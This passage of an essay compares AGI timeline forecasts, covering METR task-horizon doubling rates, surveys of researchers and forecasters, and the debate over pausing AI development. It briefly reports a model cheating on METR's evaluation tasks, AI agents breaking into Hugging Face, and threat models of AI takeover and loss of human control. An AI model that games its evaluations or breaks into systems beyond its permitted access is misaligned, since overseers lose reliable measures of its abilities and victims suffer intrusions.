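| 16 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work, October 2026 | 4 months | 9.3 | November 2029 |

The fastest and slowest rates both come from METR's January 2026 figures. The horizon doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Someone who thinks a lasting new trend began in 2024 will use 89 days, while someone who thinks AI got a one-time boost will use something closer to 196. That choice alone moves the date by 13 months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

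Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent makes the projected date most of another year later. Naam reads the 80 percent horizon on METR's chart as four hours, which would make that date about six weeks earlier. The last row uses Naam's adjusted figure for real work inside OpenAI. He thinks that figure is growing more slowly, so he would presumably expect a date later than 2029.

A report on GPT-6 Astra already allows a rough check on the doubling time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report, which says that Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time would give a horizon of about 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. The 89-day doubling time would give about 62 hours, and the 196-day one about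 25. Four months fits best, though "about a work week" is imprecise and Kinniment and colleagues had changed the set of tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's level, it will reach month-long tasks in April 2027.

The forecasts differ more for longer tasks. In *Well, That Happened Fast*, treeofwoe quotes the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which extended METR's chart in early 2026 by assuming that task length doubles about every seven months. Sequoia expected agents to do year-long tasks reliably by 2034. If task length instead doubles every four months, starting from Opus 4.6, AI would have an even chance of completing such tasks by mid-2028.

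All these calculations assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate and that the starting value is right. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach month-long tasks between July 2026, which has passed, and October 2027. GPT-5.6 Sol is an even less useful starting point because, depending on how METR scored its cheating, either the model could already do month-long tasks when METR tested it in June or the trend wouldn't reach them until October 2027. METR thinks the wording of the prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

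A system with a 167-hour horizon might still do badly at other kinds of work, so it would not necessarily be an AGI. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them, and 25 percent in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon AI would need to automate programming, and they doubt that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough. They are forecasting an "automated coder", AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had earlier cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that revision alone brings the date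 forward by about six months.

Harm can also come before or after AI is able to complete a month-long task. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before any date in the table, but a lasting loss of human control might require strategic skills that no software task measures.

### What each group is forecasting

The AI Futures Project publishes the best-known forecast of short timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues released the latest edition, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), on 10 November. Longer timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts along with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

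AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish in leading AI journals and at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes AI Impacts' fourth survey, which came out in September 2026 but dates from December 2024. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Its figures here are from July 2026.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Method | Date |
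|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Extrapolations and a model | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | The same | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system, by stricter tests | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
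| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Survey of 1,580 researchers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can take over every occupation | The same survey | 2098 |

The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80 percent, or about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in a later year. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The superforecasters' date, with the same condition, was 2047.

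The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If AI caused 80 percent of that doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, then AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of the project's model.

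Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. They also returned to their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's effect had reached 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a smaller effect of 1.2 times in May.

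The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, since several of them rely on recent data from Anthropic. The filtered simulations also show outcomes that had a very low probability in the model, where any mistake in its assumptions could matter a lot. METR's estimate is uncertain too. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations.

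If the true speed-up were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation would put AI's share of it at about 1.2 times. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so there would be little reason for a sudden change of forecast.

Others who took METR's report seriously drew different conclusions. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI would be unlikely to set a target it thought was decades too early,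 though a target isn't a forecast.

### Different definitions and different beliefs

The two AI Impacts dates, 2042 and 2098, are 56 years apart but come from the same survey. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably take over every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of nurses and judges, while "task" makes them think of things a computer already does. Whatever the reason, the answers depend partly on how the question was worded, and quoting only one date hides this.

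Metaculus's two dates are four years apart because the stricter question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a complicated model car, while the weaker one requires no robotics. The same person could consistently give both answers.

Differing definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's, so most of it must be a difference in belief. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder goal about an even chance before 2028, while the median expert on the institute's panel gives 2050 for the easier one.

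Some of the disagreement may come from different evidence, because the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's visit to Anthropic. But in April Kokotajlo already expected an automated coder by mid-2028. To expect AI that outperforms the best experts by 2028, someone has to believe that AI is already speeding up its own research substantially, that this speedup will keep growing, and that skill at easily checked work will spread to work that needs judgement. Someone who doubts only the last of these might expect superhuman programmers in 2028 and still agree with the panel about everything else.

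Moving AGI from 2028 to 2050 could postpone a lasting loss of control by decades, but it would not postpone break-ins by AI agents.

### A survey of 103 researchers

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked AI researchers whether AGI already existed. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent said AGI already existed. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years, while 3.9 percent thought it was impossible.

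Far fewer, 5.9 percent, thought superintelligence already existed. Cybernews defined superintelligence as AI that considerably outperforms the best human experts across many intellectual fields. About a fifth expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7 percent expected it to take more than 25 years.

The survey also asked what these goals would take. For AGI, 52.4 percent thought researchers would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 percent thought current methods might be enough and 19.4 percent thought they were enough. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6 percent, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

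Many of these researchers evidently thought AGI needed a breakthrough but was close or already here. About 66 percent thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4 percent thought it needed a breakthrough. Those shares add up to about 118 percent, so at least 18 percent of the researchers must have given both answers. Some may think the breakthrough has already happened, and others may expect it soon.

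The sample was small, so the 22.3 percent who said AGI existed were only 23 people, and the 5.9 percent who said the same of superintelligence were about six. Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample, the first figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Respondents had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints, which is a fairly loose requirement. People who answer an online survey about AI's dangers may also worry about them more than those who ignore it. About 44 percent of respondents were in Europe and only 21 percent in North America, where most of the leading companies are. The survey is good evidence that researchers disagree widely, but it doesn't show exactly how many hold each view.

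### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes able to do AI research and then improves very quickly. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, the real world is five months ahead of the scenario by that measure.

By another measure, the length of software tasks AI can complete, the scenario was much too early. Naam notes that in the scenario, by late 2026 AI could complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. METR's chart had reached tasks that take people about a week. If "months" means two months, AI was about three doublings behind, or a year at the current rate. For real work inside AI companies, Naam estimates that the scenario's task lengths were more than a hundred times too long.

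Both assessments could be right. An AI agent that can't work alone for a month can still speed up a month-long project if a person divides the work into pieces. *AI 2027* may therefore have been wrong about how independently AI would work but roughly right, or even too cautious, about how much it would help.

Surveys of researchers have erred in a more consistent direction. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task better than people by 2061. Later surveys moved that date to 2059, 2047 and 2042. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) recorded the largest jump, from 2059 to 2047, when it surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out.

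If a group's forecasts were as good as the available evidence allowed, new evidence would be about as likely to move them later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers were slow to change their minds. But three is a small number, and each survey sampled a somewhat different group. Only 10 percent of those invited to the latest survey replied, and it probably under-represented people at the leading AI companies.

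The Forecasting Research Institute writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is also substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because benchmarks have improved faster than AI's performance on real work.

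The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts quickly. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029, and by April it was mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought it likely to arrive in 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast after a surprise, but a date that can move by more than a year in three months is not precise enough to plan around.

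### Why the median is a poor guide

Suppose a government wants certain safeguards ready before a dangerous kind of AI arrives. Let each year that the safeguards are late cost a, and each year that they are early cost b. The expected cost is lowest if the government picks the date by which the chance that the AI has arrived is

b/(a + b)

If being late and being early are equally bad, the government should have the safeguards ready by the median date, when there is a 50 percent chance that the AI has arrived. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the safeguards should be ready by the time that chance reaches 10 percent. In that case, someone who thinks the chance will reach 10 percent in 2032 and 50 percent in 2050 should aim for 2032.

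People whose median forecasts for superintelligence are decades apart can still agree about what to do next year, as long as they both see a real chance that it arrives early. A median published alone leaves out the probability of early arrival, which is the number a planner most needs.

Many researchers think acting too late could be catastrophic. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cautions against trusting their accuracy. But even a much lower chance would justify a lot of effort to reduce it.

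The formula can also support waiting, because acting early has drawbacks. A halt to AI development would delay new medicines as well as new dangers. Government rules written for the AI of 2027 might be useless or harmful by 2040. A false alarm makes the next one easier to ignore. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* add that attention to speculative disasters takes effort away from present problems such as discrimination and invasions of privacy.

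Putting an outside evaluator in an AI company costs little even if AGI is 25 years away, while stopping all work on advanced models for 25 years would cost a lot. So a low chance of AGI arriving early can justify the evaluator without justifying the halt. thezvi makes the related point that a plan needs to work whether superintelligence comes in 2027 or takes longer.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

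Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight* describes a statement, made well before 2026, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. More recently, heads of leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. Amodei did so in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him, according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*.

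People who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 tend to want more than a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues would like the whole industry to pause until governments can reach an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

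Some people who give later dates also support slowing down. In the Cybernews survey, 39.2 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI and another 15.7 percent wanted to suspend it temporarily, while 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace. Only 20.4 percent thought the main danger of the next ten years was AI pursuing goals its designers hadn't intended, while 37.9 percent named deliberate misuse by people. A slower pace could also help with misuse, even if AGI isn't close.

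Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, called fears of extinction complete nonsense, according to Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости... ИИ може да ни заличи*. He has a financial interest in dismissing them.

A more serious reply is that if a careful company stops, a careless one may take the lead. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says developers carry on despite the risk because of this belief and commercial incentives. The Trump administration has also pressed American companies to stay ahead of China.

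Geoffrey Irving, another AI researcher, answers that companies exaggerate how hard it is to stop by presenting it as a coordination problem, when any of them could stop alone. They could, but the time gained would depend on their rivals. If the leading company stopped and its closest rival, four months behind, kept going, the world would gain about four months. That might be enough to fix a known security flaw, but probably not to solve alignment.

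Competition with China is also a weaker argument for speed than it seems, because China could gain much of the benefit even if an American company develops the technology first. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

A successful slowdown would also make the early forecasts harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. If companies do slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears, that won't show the forecast was wrong.
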